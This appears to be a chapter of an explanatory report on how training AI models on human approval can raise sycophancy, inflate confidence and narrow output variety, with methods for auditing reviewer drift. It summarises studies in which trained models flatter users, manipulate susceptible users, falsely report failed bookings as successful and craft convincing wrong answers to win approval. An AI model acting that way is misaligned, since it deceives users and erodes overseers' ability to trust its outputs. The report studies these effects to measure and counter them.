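Han and colleagues consider the lighter weight a good balance and recommend using the prediction of hearts only alongside other checks. They found that training mainly made the chatbot's tone more positive.

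*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users included a false belief. The training aimed at warmth rather than approval, but if users reward warmth, training on their reactions could have similar effects.

### When training increases sycophancy

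People don't have to prefer flattery in general for training to make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model against a reward learned from people's choices between answers. In an idealised version, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

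P(y) × e^(βr(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the training. Training makes each answer more or less common depending on its reward.

Suppose a user states something false, and a model agrees 20% of the time. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, the formula gives:

| Agreement before training | Reward for agreeing, minus reward for correcting | Agreement when β = 1 | Agreement when β = 2 |
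|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | −1 | 8% | 3% |
| 1% | +1 | 3% | 7% |

The same training can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. A model that almost never agreed with false claims before training changes much less.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers had designed the questions to put pressure on the model, so the share may differ in everyday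 conversations.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the first row of the table, this penalty would subtract 1 from the reward for agreeing, which would keep agreement at 20%. The researchers did not test the penalty, and a developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement in order to apply it.

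They suspect the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that matches it. This could make users' ratings riskier than those of independent reviewers, but they have not tested that either.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, based on three datasets of people's choices between answers. In all three, people more often preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

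The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral and personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which used participants recruited from five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred less agreement. This fits the suspicion about people rating answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in participants, topics and instructions.

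Bhattacharjee and colleagues then looked for other causes of sycophancy. Replacing people with an automated judge didn't necessarily remove the problem. When they told the judge to emphasise values such as supportiveness, which they had selected as likely to cause trouble, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when they told it to play these values down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Information about a person can therefore make a model more agreeable without further training.

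### Different behaviour for susceptible users

If a model knows something about the person giving feedback, training can teach it to treat people differently. Suppose 98% of users prefer honest advice and 2% reward a chatbot for supporting a harmful plan:

| | Positive feedback from most users | Positive feedback from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 60% | 20% | 59.2% |
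| Support for everyone's harmful plans | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Support for the 2%, honest advice for others | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

Supporting everyone's plans would be a disaster for the overall rating, but doing it only for the 2% gives the highest rating of all.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users to win their approval. They repeatedly trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, users discussed harmful habits with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging their habits, it learned to recognise those users from background information and encourage them, while giving most other users appropriate advice.

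In another scenario, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when it admitted the failure. The researchers then had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

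Adding standard safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much either, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The models did score better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but those tests had already missed much of the harmful behaviour, particularly when it affected only a few users.

The simulation shows what behaviour training can produce, but not how many real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users susceptible, and many of those users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The models still learned to target susceptible users when the researchers left out these direct descriptions.

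An invoice assistant could develop a milder version of the problem. If junior clerks approve more wrong codes than senior clerks, and the assistant knows who will review each invoice, training on approvals could teach it to propose different codes to each group.

### Wrong answers that look right

Approval can also rise because wrong answers become harder to recognise. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge work a model produced before and after its training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

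The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a trial run had checked programs in a similar way.

| | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Increase in overall approval |
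|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training raised f in the formula for approval rates but hardly improved π, the share of correct answers. The evaluators hadn't become less careful. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers on the reading task and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

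When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The training method was the same, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs in the code, which they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They acknowledge that their evidence is only partial, but argue that the bugs are serious enough to cast doubt on the original conclusions.

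People approved more wrong answers from the models in the original experiment, so such a model is possible. It is unclear whether ordinary training on reviewers' judgements would produce one. Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users, and he, Chandna and Fluri stress in their criticism that feedback from users differs from feedback from paid annotators. An important difference is that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

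### Why trained models report more confidence

Training on people's preferences can also inflate the confidence a model reports. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, adding a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the answer.

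A model can get a higher reward by reporting high confidence, whether or not its answer is right. On a test of common-sense questions, models gave a wide range of confidence scores before they were trained on preferences, but afterward their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

A system such as Hedwig uses a model's stated confidence to help decide when to ask for approval. If earlier training has inflated that confidence, the agent may ask too rarely from the start, before the developer has made any decisions.

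Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and calculates the reward as

r = q + 2(q − q̄)(c − 0.5)

Here q is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, q̄ is a running average of such rewards, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, the rewards for a good and a poor answer would be:

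| Reward for the answer alone | With confidence of 0.9 | With confidence of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. Both remedies reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first remedy reduced one model's calibration error by 6.4 points and increased its accuracy by 2.7 points.

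Both remedies rely on people's preferences to judge an answer's quality, without checking whether it is correct, so they work best when people tend to prefer right answers. If clerks keep approving "Repairs and maintenance" for new boilers, that code will receive an above-average reward, and the second remedy will train the assistant to propose it with high confidence.

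## Retraining on accepted outputs and the loss of variety

A developer can also train on approvals without calculating a reward. The simplest way is to retrain the model only on the outputs that people accepted. This method applies to any generative model, meaning one that produces text, images or code. A recommender, which picks items such as films or songs for each user, learns from clicks in much the same way. Both tend to offer more of what people already accept most often, so their output becomes less varied.

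The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures for each request, and they choose which to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that the JourneyDB dataset collects the chosen pictures. Anyone who trains a new model on JourneyDB is therefore training on another model's accepted outputs.

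### Two styles of description

Suppose the invoice assistant also writes a one-line description for each entry in the accounts. Half of its descriptions name the supplier first and half name the work first. Reviewers accept 90% of the supplier-first descriptions and 80% of the work-first ones. Out of 1,000 descriptions, they accept 450 supplier-first and 400 work-first. If the retrained model copies that mix, it will use the supplier-first style 52.9% of the time.

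Each further round multiplies the ratio between the styles by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. After n rounds the ratio is 1.125ⁿ:

| Rounds of retraining | Share of supplier-first descriptions | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 87.6% |
| 20 | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| 40 | 99.1% | 89.9% |

Reviewers liked the work-first style nearly as much, but after 20 rounds only about one description in twelve uses it. This loss of variety has raised the acceptance rate by four points, so a manager who watched only that rate would see steady improvement.

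A smaller difference in acceptance rates leads to the same result more slowly. If reviewers accepted 90% of one style and 89% of the other, the first would need about 210 rounds to reach 91% of outputs.

### Why selection uses up variety

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, a reviewer sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. If pₜ(x) is the probability that the model produces output x in round t, then for large K

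pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^(r(x)) / (the average of e^r)

Outputs with above-average e^r become more common, and the others become rarer. The two-style example follows the same formula, with the acceptance rate in place of e^r. The effect is weaker when reviewers choose between only a few outputs.

In the two-style example, each round raises the average acceptance rate by the variance of the acceptance rates divided by their average, which is 0.0025/0.85, or 0.3 percentage points, in the first round. The improvement therefore stops once all the remaining outputs are accepted at the same rate. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, for large K, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reward-based training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty has a weight of 1/t, so more rounds act like a weaker penalty.

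The proof assumes that reviewers' tastes never change, that reviewers choose according to the formula, and that rewards have an upper limit. It also assumes that the model trains only on its own accepted outputs and learns to reproduce them exactly. Under these conditions, the model keeps all the outputs that tie for the highest reward, in their original proportions. A real model trains on a limited sample, so it could also lose a rare style by chance.

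The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and 2,500 were kept for retraining. An image classifier stood in for the reviewers. When the classifier favoured planes, the generator was making almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the classifier favoured any picture it could identify confidently, whatever its class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, probably because some classes were easier to recognise.

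The assumption that tastes stay fixed is doubtful, since people can come to share a system's bias. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that tastes shift towards whatever the model produces. They prove that an output that starts with a large enough advantage can then displace all others.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, planes rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users started out preferring cats, cats became dominant instead. The test is weak evidence about changing tastes, because the users initially liked only one class and their tastes moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round.

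### Adding back the original mix

One remedy is to include some of the original data in every round. Suppose 20% of the training data comes from the original, equal mix of descriptions, and the other 80% from newly accepted ones. If the supplier-first share is p, the next share is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9p / (0.8 + 0.1p)

This settles at 61% instead of 100%. Even a small amount of original data helps:

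| Original data in each round | Long-run share of supplier-first descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 53% |

The added data doesn't have to be an equal mix. If 62% of it were work-first descriptions, the two styles would stay level.

Wei and colleagues used the same idea to make data collection cheaper. They wanted each of four classes of picture, which they treated as expensive to collect, to make up at least 8% of the output. When half of the training data was an even mix of real pictures, the cost was 41,000 units and all four classes fell short. Raising the share of real data to 80% met the target but cost 65,600 units. A mix weighted towards the expensive classes met it for about 44,000, with only a third of the training data real.

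Ferbach and colleagues prove that the output stays within a set distance of the original mix if more than (K − 1)/K of each round's training data is original, where K is the number of outputs in each choice. For a choice between four pictures, that means more than three-quarters. Less may be enough in practice. When they used two-thirds real pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose a little.

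### Keeping all the old data

Researchers have also worried about model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs gets worse until it is useless. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that many of the studies that raised this concern replaced the old data in every round. Developers may be more likely to keep the old data and add to it.

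Researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones as training data, later models made more and more errors in predicting unseen stories. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell.

A simpler statistical model explains why replacing the data each round does more damage than accumulating it. If new data replaces the old, each round adds one unit of error, so 100 rounds add 100 units. If the data accumulates, round i adds at most about 1/i² units, and the total never exceeds 1.65 units. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), later studies agree that the damage has a limit when data accumulates.

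Even with accumulation, errors rose slowly in a test with pictures of faces, and the pictures became less varied. The models still produced major differences such as gender, but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

These experiments also left out human selection, a separate cause of narrowing. Suppose the invoice assistant keeps its original descriptions and adds an equally large batch of accepted ones each round. After 20 rounds, the supplier-first share is 58% instead of 91%, and reaching 91% would take more than a billion rounds. When acceptance rates differ only slightly, keeping the old data almost solves the problem.

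Keeping the old data helps less when the gap between acceptance rates is larger. If reviewers accepted 90% of one style and 45% of the other, the first style's share would reach 83% after 20 rounds even with all the old data. Keeping the old data also helps less when the dataset grows quickly. At the original rates of 90% and 80%, the supplier-first share would reach about 76% after 20 rounds if each new batch were as large as all the earlier data combined.

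People can add variety by editing what a model proposes. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a code-completion system at Tencent that learns from the code programmers end up keeping, including code the model didn't suggest. Its acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. They did not report whether its suggestions became more or less varied.

The system gives less weight to edits to which its model assigns very low probability, to filter out large pasted blocks and personal habits. This could also remove rare but good solutions. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a compromise, such as a quick workaround.

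### Narrowing in recommenders

Recommenders can narrow people's choices even if their tastes stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or 33%.

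When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices briefly became more alike, then returned to the level an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes would produce. With repeated retraining, every recommender except a random one pushed similarity above that level, and similarity kept rising without making users better off. The users who benefited least tended to become the most like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues accept some similarity, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

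In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interests changed in response to recommendations. Each recommender showed five of 100 items at a time. All except the random one soon concentrated on the five items whose appeal grew most through repetition. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly narrowed faster than two that had to learn them, so better predictions did not prevent the narrowing. Some random exploration and a steady supply of new items could slow it.

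Jiang and colleagues designed the simulated user so that interest in any item shown often enough would eventually become extreme. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing recommenders, but it can't show how often real people behave this way.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the film website MovieLens, which found that both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. They also cite studies of online news that found evidence against narrowing, and a Facebook study in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

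*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the feedback loop using real data from online shopping and music streaming. When people's reliance on recommendations stayed constant, each person's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) notes that results on real platforms depend heavily on the algorithm. In its field experiment, an intervention gave the recommender fresh, informative data that helped correct its mistaken estimates of users' tastes.

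### Preference collapse in language models

A language model can stop giving the answer a minority prefers after a single course of training. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so a language model trained only to maximise reward will always give that answer. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse", where a model almost completely disregards minority preferences.

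Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this brings in the original model's bias. At one setting of the penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B, but the original model gives answer A 90% of the time. After training, the probability of A is

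0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

The model still gives A 86% of the time, even though most people prefer B and the reward model is perfectly accurate.

Xiao and colleagues replace most of this penalty with a bonus for less likely answers, chosen so that a 60:40 preference between two answers should lead the model to produce them in a 60:40 ratio. This reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, both small by current standards. The Llama model's answers also more than doubled in length and scored slightly worse on a standard measure of fluency.

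*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calculates that standard training can raise people's preference ratios to the 10th or even the 100th power. A 60:40 preference becomes about 98:2 at the 10th power, and even a 51:49 preference does at the 100th. The two-style loop works the same way, since 20 rounds raise the 9:8 ratio to the 20th power.

Not every model loses variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models' outputs are more varied than the text they are meant to match. It also cites evidence that model families differ in which stage of training reduces variety most.

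### Did anyone want less variety?

Some loss of variety is an improvement, as when an assistant stops assigning different codes to the same monthly water bill. But reviewers usually judge one output at a time, so their approvals don't show what mix of outputs they would choose.

The acceptance rates of 90% and 80% could arise for different reasons. Suppose 10% of supplier-first descriptions and 20% of work-first ones leave out the invoice number, and reviewers reject only those. If one round of retraining teaches the model to always include the number, reviewers then accept everything and the supplier-first share stays at 52.9%. Retraining has removed only the faulty descriptions, as the reviewers wanted.

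Now suppose the descriptions contain no mistakes but reviewers' tastes differ, with 70% accepting both styles, 20% accepting only supplier-first descriptions and 10% accepting only work-first ones. The acceptance rates are again 90% for supplier-first and 80% for work-first, but this time the work-first style gradually disappears, although no reviewer voted for that. Overall acceptance rises from 85% to 90%, which does not show that the reviewers who accept only work-first descriptions have gone from accepting half of what they see to accepting nothing.

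When reviewers' tastes differ, a developer can give each group its own share of the training data. Suppose half of the reviewers accept 90% of style A and 30% of style B, while the other half accept 40% of A and 80% of B. If the developer pools their approvals, A is accepted 65% of the time and B 55%, so A eventually displaces B. If each group instead supplies half of the accepted examples, A settles at 75% of outputs and B at 25%.

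*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar method can preserve variety without any original data, provided the preferences are distinct enough. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated preferences for different classes. With one preference, almost all the generated pictures belonged to one class. With two equally weighted preferences, the output was about as varied as an even mix of three classes, and with five preferences, it was about as varied as an even mix of between five and six.

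When 70% of the selections followed one of two preferences, the output was almost as uniform as when all of them followed a single preference.

Preserving several preferences in the training data makes sense for the wording of a description, where reviewers can reasonably disagree. It would be a mistake for the boiler's accounting code, because reserving a share of the data for clerks who prefer "Repairs and maintenance" would keep training the assistant to choose the wrong code.

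## How to measure whether confidence has drifted

A rising approval rate can mean that an assistant has improved or that its reviewers have become less careful. The approval log looks the same either way, so a company needs other evidence. It can check outcomes, or vary what reviewers see and record how their decisions change.

Data about how reviewers work isn't enough to tell whether confidence has drifted, because a reviewer who decides quickly and rarely revises may be an expert or may not be thinking. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) studied six months of an accounting system from the company Docyt, in which bookkeepers confirm or correct a model's coding of transactions. The study built a profile that gave high marks to bookkeepers who worked briskly, behaved consistently and rarely revised their decisions, then checked whether other reviewers later overturned each bookkeeper's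 corrections. Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their own work, those whose corrections nearly always stood scored 70.1 on the profile, while those whose corrections were nearly always overturned scored 76.2.

### Two calibration tables

A calibration table groups proposals by score and shows how often each group turned out as predicted. To look for drift, a company needs one table that compares scores with approvals and another that compares them with the right codes, which it learns from careful checks. Here are both tables side by side, for 1,000 invoices in January and 1,000 in June:

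| Average score | Invoices each month | Approved, January | Right, January | Approved, June | Right, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 200 | 66% | 62% | 67% | 55% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 85% | 80% | 86% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 95% | 91% | 95% | 82% |

The scores closely match the approval rates in both months. But in the top group, the gap between the approval rate and the accuracy rate grows from 4 points to 13. That growth is drift, and it can't be detected from the approval columns alone.

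Calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of invoices, summarizes the comparison in one figure. It rises from 0.2 points in January to 0.7 in June when measured against approvals, and from 4.1 to 12.4 when measured against the right codes. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, warn that this measure comes out too high when groups are small. Even if a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, the observed rate in a check of only 20 proposals will miss 90% by about 5 points on average.

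Docyt's system shows how good the approval table can look by itself. Sinha and Pandey trained a score to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm a code, using signals such as past confirmation rates for the vendor and the category. Its calibration error was 3.7 points on businesses outside the training data. But the study doesn't report how often the confirmed codes were right. It tracked later reversals only for corrections, which left out the 71% of predictions that bookkeepers had confirmed unchanged.

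A table for all invoices can also hide a problem with one type. Brom and Weigang tested models that choose an answer from a list, and set a threshold on English requests so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right. For the commercial model Jev, the same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other languages. The invoice company should have a separate table for boilers and other equipment, if it can check enough of those invoices.

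### Auditing what nobody reviewed

The clerk never sees auto-approved invoices, so the company has to pick some of them for checking. Brom and Weigang did this in simulations of a model whose inputs or labels changed partway through. People reviewed every low-confidence answer, plus a random 5% of the answers the model had accepted by itself. The researchers used only the random 5% to watch for drift, because the error rate among low-confidence answers is weak evidence about the high-confidence ones.

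Suppose the invoice assistant handles 10,000 invoices. Careful reviewers check all 1,000 of those with low scores and find 200 errors. The assistant auto-approves the other 9,000, and an auditor checks a random 5% of them:

| | Invoices | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 200 |
| Auto-approved | 9,000 | 450 | 27 | 6% | 540 |
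| Total | 10,000 | 1,450 | 227 | | 740 |

The raw error rate is 227 out of 1,450, or 15.7%. This is far too high for the company as a whole, because low-score invoices make up 10% of the total but 69% of the checks. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each checked case as 1 divided by its chance of being checked. A low-score invoice counts once and an audited auto-approval counts twenty times:

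(1 × 200 + 20 × 27) / 10,000 = 7.4%

The weighted error rate across all the company's invoices is 7.4%. The rate for auto-approved invoices is 6%, which is the figure to compare with their confidence scores. Those invoices all scored above 0.95, so the assistant predicted that fewer than 5% of them would have errors.

The raw rate also understates drift. If the error rate among auto-approved invoices doubled to 12%, the auditor would find 54 errors instead of 27. The raw rate would rise by less than two points, to 17.5%, while the weighted rate would rise from 7.4% to 12.8%. An auditor who checked only the low-score invoices would find a 20% error rate both times.

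Medical statisticians have called this problem verification bias since the 1980s. It arises in medicine because doctors tend to confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose first test looked worrying. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They show that a company can divide answers into groups by confidence, check a random sample from each and weight the results by group size. The resulting estimate of accuracy is right on average even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to define the groups.

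The sample has to be random. If the auditor picked 450 invoices for convenience, they could prove nothing about the other 8,550. The error rate among auto-approved invoices could be anything from 0.3% to 95.3%.

A company can also combine an audit with predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of the auto-approved invoices are wrong, or 270 in all. At that rate, the 450 audited invoices would contain 13.5 errors, but the auditor finds 27. Multiplying the 13.5 extra errors by 20 adds 270 to the prediction, which brings the estimate back to 540. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar method and shows that it stays unbiased even when the prediction model is wrong, provided the evaluator fixes each case's chance of an audit beforehand. Better predictions for individual invoices make the estimate less noisy. The paper recommends random human audits over a panel of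 AI judges whenever there is a budget for them.

### How many cases to check

If an auditor checks k random cases and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. In general, it is about 3 divided by the number of cases. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses this formula to ask when someone can safely stop checking an AI system's drafts. In one example, checking costs more than it saves if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and it takes 352 error-free drafts in a row to establish that.

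| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random cases needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.5% | 598 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply only if the auditor finds nothing wrong. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, the company needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For a rate of 6% and a margin of 2 points, that is about 540. The 450 audits in the example give a margin of 2.2 points, so the true rate among auto-approved invoices could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 8.2%. The audit suggests that the scores are too high but doesn't establish it.

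Detecting a change takes even more cases, because the estimate for each period has a margin of error. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 6% to 9%, the company would need to audit about 1,200 invoices in each period.

Small audits find drift late. In Brom and Weigang's simulations, a 5% audit gave about 25 cases in each window of 500, and the system retrained when the audits made it almost certain that accuracy had fallen below 95%. It typically began its first retraining 1,924 items after new kinds of request appeared, or 2,792 items after some labels swapped meanings. A more sensitive alarm would produce more false alarms. With 25 audits per window, an alarm triggered by three or more errors would sound in 13% of windows when the true error rate was 5%, and in only 46% when the rate had doubled to 10%.

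How aud checks are divided among confidence levels matters as well as how many there are. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 test questions, most of which it had answered with high confidence. With 200 checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points when each confidence group got the same number of checks, and by 2.5 points when each group was checked in proportion to its size.

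Proportional sampling is a poor way to learn about rare cases, though. If one auto-approved invoice in 200 is for a boiler, 45 of the 9,000 are for boilers, and a 5% audit will pick about two of them. The company could check all 45 and count each once, while still counting each of the other audited invoices twenty times.

### Showing reviewers their old cases again

An audit measures the assistant's errors but doesn't explain a change in the approval rate. To find out whether the reviewers have changed, the company can add unmarked old invoices to the current queue. Each should appear as it did the first time, with the same proposed code and score. Because the invoices are the same, a reliable change in their approval rate must come from the reviewers.

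In an earlier example, the approval rate rose from 90.4% to 94.4%, either because the assistant improved or because the clerk missed more errors. A second review of January's invoices would separate the two:

| | Approval rate for new invoices | Approval rate for January's invoices, reviewed again | Wrong codes among newly approved invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has improved | 94.4% | 90.4% | 6.0% |
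| The clerk pays less attention | 94.4% | 94.4% | 16.9% |

Detecting a four-point difference would take a random batch of roughly 700 old invoices. The company can use far fewer if it picks ones that a careful check has since found to be wrong. The clerk's approval rate for those would rise from 60% to 80%, and about 80 invoices would probably be enough to detect that change. The batch has to include errors the clerk originally approved as well as ones the clerk rejected. If it contained only past rejections, the clerk would approve some the second time by chance and would seem to have become more lenient.

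Reviewers can also improve. A clerk who has taken a course on accounting standards might approve fewer old boiler invoices coded as repairs and more coded as equipment. The company therefore needs to know the right codes before it interprets a change. It should also avoid invoices the clerk is likely to remember, and make sure nothing gets paid or posted twice.

### Planting known errors

Old errors are one source of planted cases, whose right answer the company already knows. Others can be invented, like the dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw. Planting wrong codes measures f, the rate at which the clerk approves wrong proposals, and planting right ones measures s, the rate at which the clerk approves right ones. The approval formula then gives an estimate of π, the share of all proposals that are right:

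π = (approval rate − f) / (s − f)

With an approval rate of 90.4%, s at 0.98 and f at 0.60, the answer is 80%. If the estimate of f came from only 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. For a less attentive clerk with f at 0.80, it would be about 12 points, because dividing by a smaller difference between s and f magnifies the uncertainty.

Choi and colleagues apply the same formula to a company that has an AI model judge the answers and needs people only to measure the judge's mistakes. They tested 56 pairings of a model with another model as its judge. Even under ideal conditions, only six pairings needed fewer human checks than auditing the answers directly. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but would have required four times as many human checks as a direct audit. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could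 score well without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

Airports have long tested screeners with software that inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Many countries require this software, and airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of these images, 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, their detection rate will overstate how well they would find a real weapon.

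Planting errors can also change the attention it is meant to measure. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched screens full of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students also found more Ts in ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that this happened because the target seemed more common. A clerk who knows that the queue contains planted errors may therefore be more careful than one who doesn't, so the measured f could be lower than the true f in periods without planted errors.

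The benefit also depended on the planted target matching the real one. When students searched for either a T or an O, they improved mainly on the letter the researchers had planted more often. A clerk who finds planted boilers coded as stationery may still miss boilers coded as repairs. The best planted errors are probably copies of mistakes the assistant has made.

### Hiding the score

To find out how much the display influences the clerk, the company can hide the score on a random selection of invoices. In an earlier example, the clerk approved 92% of proposals scored 0.95 but would have approved only 80% without seeing the score. Comparing those two rates gives λ, the strength of the score's influence:

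λ = (0.92 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.8

A stricter version of the test hides the proposed code too, and asks the clerk to choose one from scratch.

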